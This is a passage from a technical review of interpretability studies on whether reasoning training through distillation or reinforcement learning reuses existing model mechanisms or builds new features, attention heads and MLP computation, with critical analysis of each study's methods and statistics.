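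The Llama experiment has the opposite gap, because it found a part of the mechanism for backtracking but not the procedure that uses it. Ward, Lin and colleagues added the same vector at the same layer in the base and distilled models, and only the distilled one backtracked. Turning that direction into a change of plan must therefore depend on something distillation changed, either in the later layers or in the other activations they combine with it. This supports the claim that the base model already has the relevant features, but not the stronger claim that it has the whole operation and only needs to learn when to use it. If the stronger claim were true, adding the vector to the base model should have had some effect.

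It is still unclear how much new machinery the missing link requires. The rank-1 adapters suggest that it could be small, but their developers did not trace which existing circuits the adapters connect to, and Ward, Lin and colleagues did not identify the components that read the backtracking direction. If one or two existing components only became more sensitive to that direction, "reuse" would describe the change well. If distillation instead created attention heads to read it, most of the mechanism would be new even though the direction was already in the base model. Venhoff and colleagues tested whether the base model also had the operations themselves by building hybrid models, which steer a base model while it writes.

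## The case that training builds new features and attention heads

When Ward, Lin and colleagues added a backtracking direction from base Llama to both the base model and the distilled model, only the distilled model backtracked, so distillation must have changed something that responds to the direction. If that change added new parts, comparing the two networks part by part should reveal them. One 2025 study reports new features in reasoning models and another reports new attention heads, but later work has raised doubts about how both studies counted them.

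### Features specific to distilled models

In March 2025, Baek and Tegmark compared Qwen models of three sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights) with their R1-distilled versions. They trained crosscoders on the residual stream halfway through each network. Most features were shared, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially towards either end of the NRN scale, where features are specific to one model. The average NRN was highest for the 14-billion-weight pair, which they take as a sign that larger models may gain more new features from distillation.

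They sorted the features by NRN and had GPT-4o-mini describe the 100 at each end. The features most specific to the distilled models included ones for self-reflection and verification. The self-reflection feature was active in a passage where the model worked out where a triangle's altitudes meet and then wrote "Wait". The verification feature was active where the model checked a program's rule against a test case.

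When they ablated features with an NRN above 0.5, the logits of "Wait", "Therefore", "Alternatively" and "But" fell almost only in the distilled models. This is weaker evidence for new features than it seems, because part of the difference may come from how they selected the features. Most features have an NRN close to 0.5, so the ablated ones probably included many that the models share. The ablated features also have larger directions in the distilled model. If each model loses its own version of the direction, ablating a feature with an NRN of 0.75 removes a vector three times as large from the distilled model as from the base model.

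Steering gives more direct evidence that some features affect how long the model thinks. When asked for 5 − 1, the distilled model normally subtracts, checks the result by addition and answers. With a single feature's direction added, it continued with examples involving coins, a number line, fingers and apples, and repeatedly questioned an answer it had already confirmed. Another direction, which Baek and Tegmark link to concluding words such as "Therefore", shortened the reasoning. When asked for the next number after 16, 32 and 48, the model without steering tried multiplication and then an algebraic formula, while the steered model identified the constant difference, checked it once and answered 64.

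These are individual examples, so they don't show how reliable the effect is. A strong steering effect doesn't mean that a feature is new, because a direction computed from base Llama's activations also made the distilled Llama model backtrack more.

Baek and Tegmark also tested whether distillation changes how a model arranges ordinary concepts. If the step from "man" to "woman" matches the step from "king" to "queen", the four activations form a parallelogram. Writing $\mathbf{m}$, $\mathbf{w}$, $\mathbf{k}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ for the activations of the four words, this loss is then zero:

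$$\frac{\|(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{m})-(\mathbf{q}-\mathbf{k})\|}{\sqrt{\|\mathbf{m}\|^2+\|\mathbf{w}\|^2+\|\mathbf{k}\|^2+\|\mathbf{q}\|^2}}$$

The base model generally had the lower loss at 1.5 billion weights, but at 14 billion the distilled model did better on every type of word pair. If that improvement is real, distillation reorganised concepts the model already had, rather than simply reusing them or adding new features.

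### How edge attribution finds a circuit

A crosscoder shows what differs between two models at one layer, but not which components carry out the computation. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for those components by finding circuits before and after training. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge connects two nodes if the output of one feeds into the other.

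Activation patching measures an edge's importance directly. Researchers run the model on a "clean" text that shows the behaviour and a "corrupted" text that doesn't. They replace the clean value on one edge with the corrupted value and measure how much the output changes. This takes a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the edges at once, which takes only a small, fixed number of runs (*Beyond Patching*, 2026).

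The simplest estimate multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient at the clean text. This fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose the output equals an activation $z$ up to $z=1$ and stays at 1 after that. If the clean value is 2 and the corrupted value is 0, patching changes the output by 1. But the gradient at $z=2$ is zero, so the estimate is zero too. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) solves this problem by averaging the gradient along the path between the two inputs. In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the estimate becomes 2 × 0.5 = 1, the correct answer. The full score for an edge from $u$ to $v$ is

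$$\text{score}(u\to v) = (z_u - z'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial(\text{input of }v)}\right|_{z'+\frac{k}{m}(z-z')}$$

where $z$ is the clean input, $z'$ is the corrupted one, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on each, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved.

Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges and then dropped the weaker ones. They call a head "emergent" if it belongs to the trained model's circuit but not to the original model's. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has 336 attention heads both before and after training, so an emergent head is an existing head whose score rose above a cut-off.

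Their choice of texts is a more serious problem. For a reasoning model, the clean text began in that model's conversational style ("Okay, so I have this problem"), and the corrupted text was the original model's more formal opening. For the original model, they swapped the two. The comparison between circuits therefore varies the text as well as the weights, and a head that merely responds to a conversational opening could be counted as an emergent reasoning head. The method also needs the clean and corrupted texts to align, and openings that two models wrote freely rarely will.

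### Lasting heads after SFT, changing heads under RL

The original model's circuit for AIME problems contained 56 attention heads. The distilled 1.5-billion-weight model's circuit included 32 heads that were not in the original circuit. It also kept about two-thirds of the original heads and all the original MLP layers, so Park and colleagues conclude that distillation extends the existing circuit rather than replacing it.

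Park and colleagues also trained the original model themselves and recorded its circuit every 100 steps. SFT on reasoning text produced 34 emergent heads. About half of them appeared in the first 100 steps, and most were still there at the end. GRPO training produced 19 on competition mathematics and 20 on GSM8K. Under GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the reward. They interpret this as a search in which training adds heads to the circuit and removes those that don't improve the reward.

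GRPO's low learning rate may offer a simpler, though incomplete, explanation. In the main experiment it was one-fortieth of SFT's, and with such small changes to the weights, heads near the cut-off could enter and leave the circuit without any search. But when Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B with an even lower rate for GRPO, many more heads appeared after step 500, in a pattern closer to SFT's. They suggest that a model that is weaker at mathematics needs broader changes. If so, the number of emergent heads depends on the starting model as well as the training method.

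The SFT run is also a poor example of successful distillation, because it made the model worse overall. After SFT, the model newly failed more problems than it newly solved, often because it replaced a short calculation with a long, indirect one. GRPO on GSM8K helped at first. Within about 200 steps, it raised accuracy from 13.3% to about 20% on AIME and from 56% to about 67% on MATH500, though part of these gains disappeared with further training.

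Some of the 32 heads counted in the distilled model may reflect the comparison model's instruction training rather than distillation. Park and colleagues compared the distilled model with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, but DeepSeek built it from the version without instruction training.

Park and colleagues also studied Qwen3-8B, which writes or skips a long chain of thought depending on a setting in the prompt. They found no heads that belonged only to the thinking mode. The two modes' circuits largely overlapped, and the non-thinking mode used more heads. Long reasoning in this model therefore doesn't seem to rely on a separate set of heads, although training could have created heads that both modes use.

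### What happened when the researchers removed the heads

To test whether the emergent heads matter, Park and colleagues set the output of roughly five to ten of them to zero in the distilled models. For comparison, they did the same with heads found only in the original model's circuit and with heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The AMC is an easier competition than the AIME.

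| Distilled model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| Qwen-1.5B | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen-1.5B | Original model only | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| Qwen-1.5B | TriviaQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| Qwen-7B | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
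| Qwen-7B | Original model only | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen-7B | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

The AIME has only 30 problems. In the smaller model, the fall from 30.0% to 26.6% on AIME 2024 is a fall from nine correct answers to eight. In the larger model, the score rose from 40.0% to 53.3%, or from 12 correct answers to 16, when the heads that supposedly support reasoning were missing. Every AIME score in the table is a whole number of problems, which suggests one attempt at each. With an average success rate near 47%, the difference between two such runs has a standard error of up to

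$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.47\times 0.53}{30}} \approx 0.13$$

or 13 percentage points. The rise in the larger model is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. It is not good evidence that the emergent heads do harm, and the one-problem fall in the smaller model is even weaker evidence that they help.

The best evidence for the emergent heads is that the smaller model lost accuracy on all four benchmarks without them. But it lost more on GPQA and the AMC without the heads found only in the original model's circuit, which distillation had supposedly made less important. The larger model's scores show no consistent pattern. The scores of zero without the TriviaQA heads are also hard to interpret as a loss of reasoning, because a model that gets every question wrong, including multiple-choice ones, has probably stopped writing usable answers.

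Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a related problem with circuits in general when they applied the same attribution method to five models and six tasks with one-token answers. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. Most of the components that the circuits shared were MLP layers, so this doesn't rule out specialised heads. But the few heads that appeared in every task's circuit had general-purpose roles. A second attribution method produced circuits that shared only 23% of their combined components with those from the first, so whether a head counts as emergent may depend on the method.

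In another test, Park and colleagues removed about ten of the heads that had emerged under SFT, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The table for this experiment lists Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with its scores from before any SFT: 13.3% on AIME 2024, 38.5% on the AMC and 56.0% on MATH500. Without the heads, the scores were 0%, 0.05% and 0.1%. So the original model apparently already depended on these heads, although they had not been in its circuit. SFT may have given them a larger role.

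Changing the strength of the heads gave equally unclear results. Park and colleagues took heads that emerged under GRPO on GSM8K and scaled their output in the original model. Halving the output raised the MATH500 score from 56.0% to 63.0%, and multiplying it by 1.3 raised the score to 60.2%. Both changes lowered the AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 3.3%. If the heads simply contributed to mathematical reasoning, strengthening and weakening them should have had opposite effects.

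Setting a head's output to zero is a harsh test because it removes both the head's response to the current text and its average output, which later layers may rely on whatever the text. Mean ablation is milder, since it replaces the output with its average and so removes only the response. In a small trial, mean-ablating five emergent heads lowered the AMC score from about 60% to about 50%, and so did mean-ablating five original heads. Park and colleagues argue that reasoning texts vary too much to provide a suitable average, which is reasonable. They therefore present their results as a test of what happens when the heads are completely off. Still, the milder test gave no sign that emergent heads matter more than original ones.

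### How a sparsity penalty makes shared features look new

Crosscoders have a problem of their own, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced to the training loss. Baek and Tegmark used the same kind of loss. It adds up the reconstruction errors for the two models and then, for each feature, a penalty equal to its score times the combined size of its two directions:

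$$\sum_k f_k\,\big(\|\mathbf{d}_k^{A}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_k^{B}\|\big)$$

The penalty keeps the number of active features low, but it can make a shared feature look specific to one model in two ways.

One is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 3 in the reasoning model and 0.4 in the base model, and the feature's score is 1. For each model, training chooses a direction of size $d$ to minimise $(c-d)^2 + d$, where $c$ is the concept's true strength in that model. The best choice is $d = c - 0.5$, or zero if $c$ is below 0.5, so the direction has size 2.5 in the reasoning model and zero in the base model. The crosscoder therefore gives the feature an NRN of 1, as though the base model lacked it, when the true value is 3/3.4, or 0.88.

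The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features. A single shared feature with score $\alpha$ and a direction of size 1 in each model has a penalty of $2\alpha$. If the crosscoder instead learns one feature only for the base model and another only for the reasoning model, each with score $\alpha$, the reconstruction is identical and the penalty is still $\alpha + \alpha = 2\alpha$. The loss therefore does not favor the shared feature. After a split, a researcher who looks only at the reasoning model's feature will think that training created it.

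Minder and colleagues developed a test for such cases, called latent scaling. It takes the feature's direction in the trained model and finds the multiple $\beta$ that best explains the earlier model's activations:

$$\beta^{A} = \arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i \|\beta f(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}^{B} - \mathbf{a}^{A}(x_i)\|^2$$

They calculate $\beta^{B}$ the same way from the trained model's activations, then take the ratio $\beta^{A}/\beta^{B}$. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the trained model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it.

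Their remedy is to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps features sparse by allowing only a fixed number to be active across each batch. It chooses those with the highest scores, scaled by the size of their directions. Splitting a shared feature into a pair uses two of these places instead of one, so training favours the shared version. Removing the penalty also removes the pressure that pushed small but useful directions to zero.

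The table compares the two kinds of crosscoder. A feature counts as new here if its direction is at most a fifth as large in the earlier model (an NRN of about 0.83 or more). It counts as false if its latent-scaling ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | New features, with penalty | False | New features, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
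| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before and after further RL | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The last row concerns a reasoning model. Nvidia trained a distilled model further with a long run of RL, and 98% of the features that seemed new afterwards had already been present. Baek and Tegmark instead compared base models with distilled ones, and distillation probably changes a model more than further RL does. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the false share was lower when training had changed the model more, so the 98% figure probably overstates the error in Baek and Tegmark's results. Even so, the rates of 50% and 67% for chat models are too high for the upper tail of an NRN distribution to be read as a count of new features.

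The artefact also weakens the claim that larger models gain more new features. Minder and colleagues noticed that activations were larger overall in the chat version of Gemma, which shifted the whole distribution towards the chat model. If distillation had a similar effect on the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, its average NRN would rise without any new features. The same risk applies to *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), which also uses a crosscoder with this penalty, and to *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), which follows Baek and Tegmark's training recipe. The steering results do not depend on the counts, because a direction can lengthen or shorten the model's thinking whether or not the base model also has it.

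### What BatchTopK can miss

A BatchTopK crosscoder can miss a new feature that is important in only one model, so finding no new features does not prove that there are none. Suppose the crosscoder has room for only one of two features. A shared feature would reduce the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, while a new one would reduce it by 1.0 in the reasoning model alone. Training the crosscoder would favor the shared feature because its total reduction is 1.2.

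Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) showed in *Delta-Crosscoder* that this happens in practice. They studied ten models with narrow extra training, for example to believe a false fact about baking. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders found a feature responsible for the trained behaviour in only about half of them. Their version, which succeeded on all ten, reserves most of the dictionary for features that differ between the two models being compared and trains those features to predict the difference in activations. It did not produce false differences when they gave it two identical models, as every relative norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) also tests crosscoders that reserve part of the dictionary this way.

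Even a feature that passes these tests may not have been built by training. Kassem and colleagues added several of the directions they found to the original models, which then showed the trained behaviour. One, for example, began to endorse the false baking advice. Training had evidently made the model use a direction it could already respond to. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that has become active in different places.

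### New computation in the MLP layers

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence for new mechanisms because it models the change in computation directly. It compares R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model DeepSeek started from. The researchers first put the original MLP layers back into the distilled model and kept everything else, including its attention heads. This hybrid showed little sign of reasoning. Its answers were only slightly longer than the original model's, and it was moderately more accurate on some mathematics benchmarks.

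The changes to the attention heads therefore can't produce long reasoning by themselves, although they may contribute to it when the distilled MLP layers are also present. Most of the gain in the rank-1 adapter experiment also came from the MLP layers. Together, these results suggest that researchers who search for new attention heads are studying a less important change than the one in the MLP layers.

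Hu, Ward and colleagues then trained a small sparse network, $T$, to supply what the original MLP layer lacked:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{original}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{distilled}}(x)$$

Each of the 28 layers has its own adapter with 8,192 features. Without the adapters, the hybrid's most likely next token differed from that of the distilled model 28.5% of the time. Adding them reduced this to between 9.2% and 13.6%, depending on how many features could be active at once. The adapted model wrote answers as long as the distilled model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained through distillation. Even the least sparse version had an average of only about ten active features per layer at each token.

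The researchers had a language model classify 7,000 of the features by the text that activated them. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, and another 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 8.6% were directly related to reasoning behaviours such as revisiting an assumption. This is a rough measure because it doesn't show how much each feature contributes. But it suggests that much of what distillation added may be knowledge of mathematics and science, which we would not have expected from either the argument about backtracking features or the one about reasoning heads.

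These results support the claim that distillation adds computation the original MLP layers did not perform, but they do not show that it adds new representations. Hu, Ward and colleagues point out that the text that activates an adapter feature shows when the new computation happens, but that the original model may already have represented what triggers it. In the Llama case, for example, a new MLP feature could respond to the original model's backtracking direction and raise the probability of "Wait".

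## The case that reinforcement learning reuses and distillation adds

The evidence for new mechanisms comes mostly from distilled models, while the behavioural evidence for reuse comes from models trained with RL, so both views could be right, each about one kind of training. Venhoff and colleagues tested this possibility in the nine-pair study with a method called constructive model diffing. They tried to rebuild the reasoning model's behaviour by steering its base model, rather than listing the differences between the two. If a few steering vectors close most of the accuracy gap, the base model probably already had the necessary operations.

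### How a hybrid model works

Venhoff and colleagues first sorted each reasoning model's sentences into categories. They gave each model about 12,000 exam questions and trained one of their small sentence-level SAEs on its answers, allowing at most three features per sentence. They settled on 5 to 15 features per model and treated each feature as a category. The categories for the smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero model include "Arithmetic Computation", "Answer Declarations", "Stating Known Equations" and "Legal Findings and Conclusions", the last of which describes a subject more than an operation.

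They then trained one steering vector per category in the base model. The reasoning model answered 9,794 questions, about half of them competition mathematics, and wrote up to 2,048 tokens for each. The base model read these answers and predicted every next token. Wherever its first choice differed from the token the reasoning model had written, the researchers used that position for training and labelled it with the category most active in the reasoning model. Suppose the reasoning model wrote "Let me check" where the base model expected "So". Training would adjust that category's vector so that adding it makes "Let" more likely. At a position with base-model activation $\mathbf{h}$ and category $c$, steering produces

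$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha(\mathbf{h}, c)\,\mathbf{v}_c$$

where $\mathbf{v}_c$ is the category's vector and $\alpha$ is a strength that a small network computes from $\mathbf{h}$. The researchers train this network together with the vectors. For a 32-billion-weight model it has about 2.6 million weights. The result resembles a rank-1 adapter, which also adds a variable amount of a fixed vector, except that here the reasoning model chooses the vector.

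To answer a new question, the base model writes the text while the reasoning model processes the same text and determines which category should come next. The hybrid then adds the matching vector to the base model's activation, without changing either model's weights.

In one example, a hybrid of Qwen2.5-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (ORZ-32B) had to find the largest possible $|a|+|b|+|c|$ when $|ax^2+bx+c|$ is at most 1 for every $x$ from 0 to 1. It wrote a program and gave 1 as the result. It then wrote that this looked too low, tried $a=8$, $b=-8$ and $c=1$, confirmed that these values met the problem's constraints, and correctly answered 17. Steering affected about 12% of the tokens, and without it the base model got the problem wrong.

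### How much of the gap the hybrids closed

The measure is gap recovery, the share of the accuracy difference between the base model and the reasoning model that the hybrid makes up. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, ORZ-32B scored 97.2% and their hybrid scored 95.5%:

$$\frac{95.5-69.5}{97.2-69.5} = \frac{26.0}{27.7} \approx 94\%$$

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B starts from the same base model, but its hybrid recovered only about 32% on the same benchmark. Average recovery was about 76% for the four pairs trained with RL alone and 11% for the four distilled pairs. For QwQ-32B, which was trained with SFT and then RL, it was about 20%. Venhoff and colleagues use the difference between the RL-only and distilled pairs to argue that RL reuses old operations and distillation adds new ones.

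The table gives the share of tokens that the hybrids steered and the category they triggered most often on MATH500.

| Reasoning model | Training | Steered, GSM8K | Steered, MATH500 | Most common category on MATH500 (share of steered tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | RL | 7.1% | 5.9% | Algebraic manipulation (36%) |
| ORZ-1.5B | RL | 8.8% | 4.9% | Substitution and computation (19%) |
| ORZ-7B | RL | 6.9% | 5.9% | Stepwise analysis (29%) |
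| ORZ-32B | RL | 11.5% | 12.2% | Performing calculations (37%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | 15.8% | 12.0% | Metacognitive self-prompts (23%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 17.6% | 12.5% | Restating the question (23%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 15.0% | 12.9% | Problem restatement (82%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 23.3% | 23.4% | Evaluating expressions (41%) |
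| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 28.6% | 22.7% | Arithmetic computation (27%) |

The distilled hybrids recovered less even though they generally steered more tokens, so their low scores don't come from steering too rarely.

### How the conclusion changed after October 2025

In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues concluded more broadly that reasoning models mainly learn when to use existing skills, and suggested that this might also explain why distillation works. They had five pairs then, four with distilled models and one with QwQ-32B, which they treated as their example of RL. On MATH500, the distilled hybrids recovered 18%, 4%, 58% and 57% of the gap, from smallest to largest, and the QwQ hybrid recovered 91%.

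In the final version, QwQ-32B recovers about 20%, and the two larger distilled models are in a group that averages 11%. The models had not changed, so the difference must come from the method.

In the October version, the hybrid tried several steering strengths at each steered token and kept the candidate token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability, so the reasoning model influenced what the hybrid wrote as well as when it steered. For the smaller models, the researchers tried up to 50 settings per token. With fewer settings, the 14-billion-weight hybrid's recovery fell from 58% to 39% on MATH500 and from 65% to zero on GSM8K. In the final version, the small trained network sets the strength instead.

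The October hybrids also used a general steering vector, trained on randomly chosen reasoning text rather than on one category. Ablations on the QwQ pair show the vector's contribution to the MATH500 score.

| Steering | MATH500 | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector and random directions | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector and category vectors, categories chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
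| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |

The general vector alone produced nearly two-thirds of the improvement. Choosing the right category at the right moment added 6.6 points over choosing at random. With 500 problems, the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points, so the benefit of timing is probably real. But timing accounts for less than a third of the hybrid's 21-point gain, which is weak evidence that reasoning models mainly learn when to use their skills.

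The prompt changed too. In the October version, Venhoff and colleagues asked the base model to explain its reasoning step by step. In the final version they asked it only to answer the question, so that any reasoning would have to come from the steering. This tests the vectors more cleanly, but it also lowers the base model's score and so widens the gap the hybrid has to close.

### Whether low recovery means a missing operation

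With the step-by-step prompt, Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.6% on GSM8K in the October version. With the plain prompt, it scored 69.5%. Other settings may also have differed, but the comparison suggests that a one-line instruction could recover about 83% of the gap to ORZ-32B without any steering:

$$\frac{92.6-69.5}{97.2-69.5} = \frac{23.1}{27.7} \approx 83\%$$

Low recovery on GSM8K can't be evidence that distillation added the operations most of its problems need, though it is usually read that way. At 32% recovery, the hybrid with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B could not have scored above 80% even if the distilled model had been perfect. The base model did much better than that when simply asked to show its steps, so it already had those operations and the steering failed to bring them out.

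The high score for RL also looks less surprising. Much of what the ORZ-32B hybrid recovered may be ordinary step-by-step working, which base models were already thought able to do. Measured from the better-prompted score of 92.6%, the hybrid's 95.5% closes about 63% of the remaining gap, which is a substantial share but only 2.9 percentage points. MATH500 is a better test because the 32-billion-weight base model scored only about 60% even with the step-by-step prompt, while the reasoning models trained from it scored 86%.

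The categories raise a similar problem. In the hybrid with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 82% of the steered tokens on MATH500 were steered toward restating the problem, and another 17% toward what the researchers call metacognitive markers. Steering the base model mostly to restate the question is a weak test of whether it can check a result or change its approach. The vectors for the RL models mostly triggered calculation and algebra, which help directly with the answer. For the smallest of those models, 32% of the steering on GSM8K was toward announcing the final answer, so some of the recovered accuracy may come from getting the base model to state its answers more clearly.

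The training text may also have put the distilled models at a disadvantage. Each example stopped after 2,048 tokens, but distilled models often write far more than that on difficult problems, so any backtracking and checking after the cutoff would have contributed nothing to the vectors.

The size of the gap also affects the share that steering recovers. If steering added 15 percentage points to any base model, it would close all of a 15-point gap but only 30% of a 50-point one. On MATH500, ORZ-1.5B scored 58.6%, whereas R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had scored 78.6% in the October version, and the two started from different base models. Comparing their recovery is therefore weak evidence about RL and distillation as methods. The 32-billion-weight pairs are a fairer comparison because they share a base model and both reasoning models score in the mid-nineties on GSM8K, although the learning rates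 were very different.

High recovery is better evidence than low recovery, but it doesn't fully separate "when" from "how". Venhoff and colleagues argue persuasively that so few vectors can't carry enough information to dictate the answers to hundreds of different problems, but the vectors can still help with the solution. If the reasoning model triggers a check just after the base model has made a mistake, it may have detected the mistake, and detecting mistakes is part of reasoning. The hybrid gets that ability from the reasoning model. The researchers also trained the vectors on text that the reasoning model generated. The result for ORZ-32B therefore shows that the base model can carry out most of the steps under another model's direction, but it doesn't show what RL had to build to direct them.

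Other methods give mixed evidence about distillation. The backtracking direction in base Llama and the rank-1 adapters both suggest that training on a teacher's text reuses much of the original network. The transcoder adapters suggest that it also adds computation to the MLP layers. Distillation could do both in the same model, and an 11% recovery rate isn't enough to determine how much each contributes.

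### How far each method shifts a model's activations

Most comparisons that don't depend on steering find that RL changes a model less than SFT does. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each method on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they used correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, with or without a long chain of thought. For RL, the model wrote its own solutions and earned a reward for correct answers. RL raised its AIME 2024 score from 13.0% to 55.7%, and SFT on the long solutions raised it to 52.0%. Because these two models improved by similar amounts, a difference in their internals can't be explained simply by one having learned much more than the other.

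To measure the internal change, the researchers found the two directions along which activations varied most at each layer. They averaged each model's position along those directions over many inputs and all layers to get a single point. The shift is the distance between the points before and after training.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
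| SFT on long solutions | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT on short solutions | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

On mathematics, SFT moved the activations more than twice as far as RL. On non-reasoning tasks, however, RL and SFT on long solutions moved them almost equally far. Yet accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, stayed near 70% after RL and fell to 42.3% after SFT on long solutions. The size of the shift therefore doesn't explain why only SFT made the model worse at following instructions. The shift was measured along two directions per layer, which may leave out the changes that matter.

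Huan and colleagues also measured reasoning models that other groups had released. The RL models generally shifted little, but so did some SFT models. OpenThinker2-7B and S1.1-7B both come from SFT on the same instruction-trained Qwen model, but the first shifted by 388.8 on mathematics and the second by 9.8. That fortyfold difference within one method is far larger than the difference between methods in the controlled experiment. S1.1-32B, also an SFT model, shifted by 2.4, slightly less than the RL-trained DAPO-Qwen-32B at 2.6.

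The controlled experiment also changed more than the kind of feedback. Huan and colleagues used a learning rate fifty times as high for SFT as for RL. They also trained the SFT model on another model's writing and the RL model on its own. Either difference could produce a larger shift. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores text that the student wrote, is one way to separate the effect of the text's source from the effect of the feedback.

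### Features that RL and SFT change

We can't tell from a single distance which features changed. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used crosscoders to compare RL and SFT versions of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, all trained on the same 47,000 problems. Most features had an NRN near 0.5 after either kind of training, but after SFT a substantial number were above 0.8, and some were close to 1. Others were close to 0, which suggests that SFT had also suppressed features of the base model. RL produced few features at either extreme. The pattern was the same in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

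Separate crosscoders can't show whether RL and SFT changed the same feature, so the researchers also trained one on all three models at once. For each feature, they divided the size of its direction in one model by the total across the three. For the SFT model, this gives

$$\text{MAS}_{\text{SFT}} = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{SFT}}\|_1}{\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\|_1 + \|\mathbf{d}^{\text{SFT}}\|_1 + \|\mathbf{d}^{\text{RL}}\|_1}$$

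A fully shared feature scores one-third for every model. If a feature's direction has size 1 in the base and RL models and size 4 in the SFT model, the feature scores 0.67 for SFT. Many features scored highly for SFT, but far fewer did for RL.

These crosscoders use the penalty that can make a shared feature look new, so the tails don't measure how many new concepts were created. The penalty was the same for both methods, though, so the contrast probably means that SFT changed feature strengths more. As in Huan and colleagues' experiment, SFT's learning rate was fifty times higher, which could explain part of the difference.

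The researchers then compared five checkpoints from each training run. They took the 50 features with the highest NRN at each checkpoint and counted how many also appeared in the next one's top 50. Many did under SFT, but almost none did under RL until late in training. This resembles the pattern Park and colleagues reported for attention heads, which kept entering and leaving the circuit under GRPO. But each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, so the same feature number may not refer to the same feature at different checkpoints. Also, if RL leaves nearly every feature's NRN close to 0.5, most of the top 50 will be nearly tied with other features, and small errors will change which ones make the list.

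Their most direct evidence for reuse concerns skills outside mathematics. They collected questions from five science and common-sense tests that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, then looked for features that were more active in the RL model at the end of the question. In Qwen3-4B, 50 features met the threshold on all five tests, and in Qwen2.5-7B, 16 did. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail between 14% and 46% of the questions. Fixing them at a high value made the base models answer between 13% and 56% correctly. The effect carried over to two tests that the researchers had not used to choose the features. Since activating these features improves the base model's answers, the base model must already have the parts that respond to them.

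The choice of questions exaggerates these effects. The base model starts with a score of 0% on them and the RL model with 100%, so any disturbance that changes answers can only help the base model and hurt the RL model. If a disturbance made the base model guess at random among the four answer options, its score would rise to about 25%. Several of the gains are larger than that, but others are smaller, and the researchers report no comparison with randomly chosen features.

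Some of the original gains may also have little to do with reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about the score expected from guessing among its five options, and RL raised this to 50.5%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before RL and 76.1% after. The smaller model may have known many of the answers but struggled with the format of the test. A set of features that helps a model choose an answer in the expected form would raise its scores on many tests.

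### How many attention heads stay in the circuit

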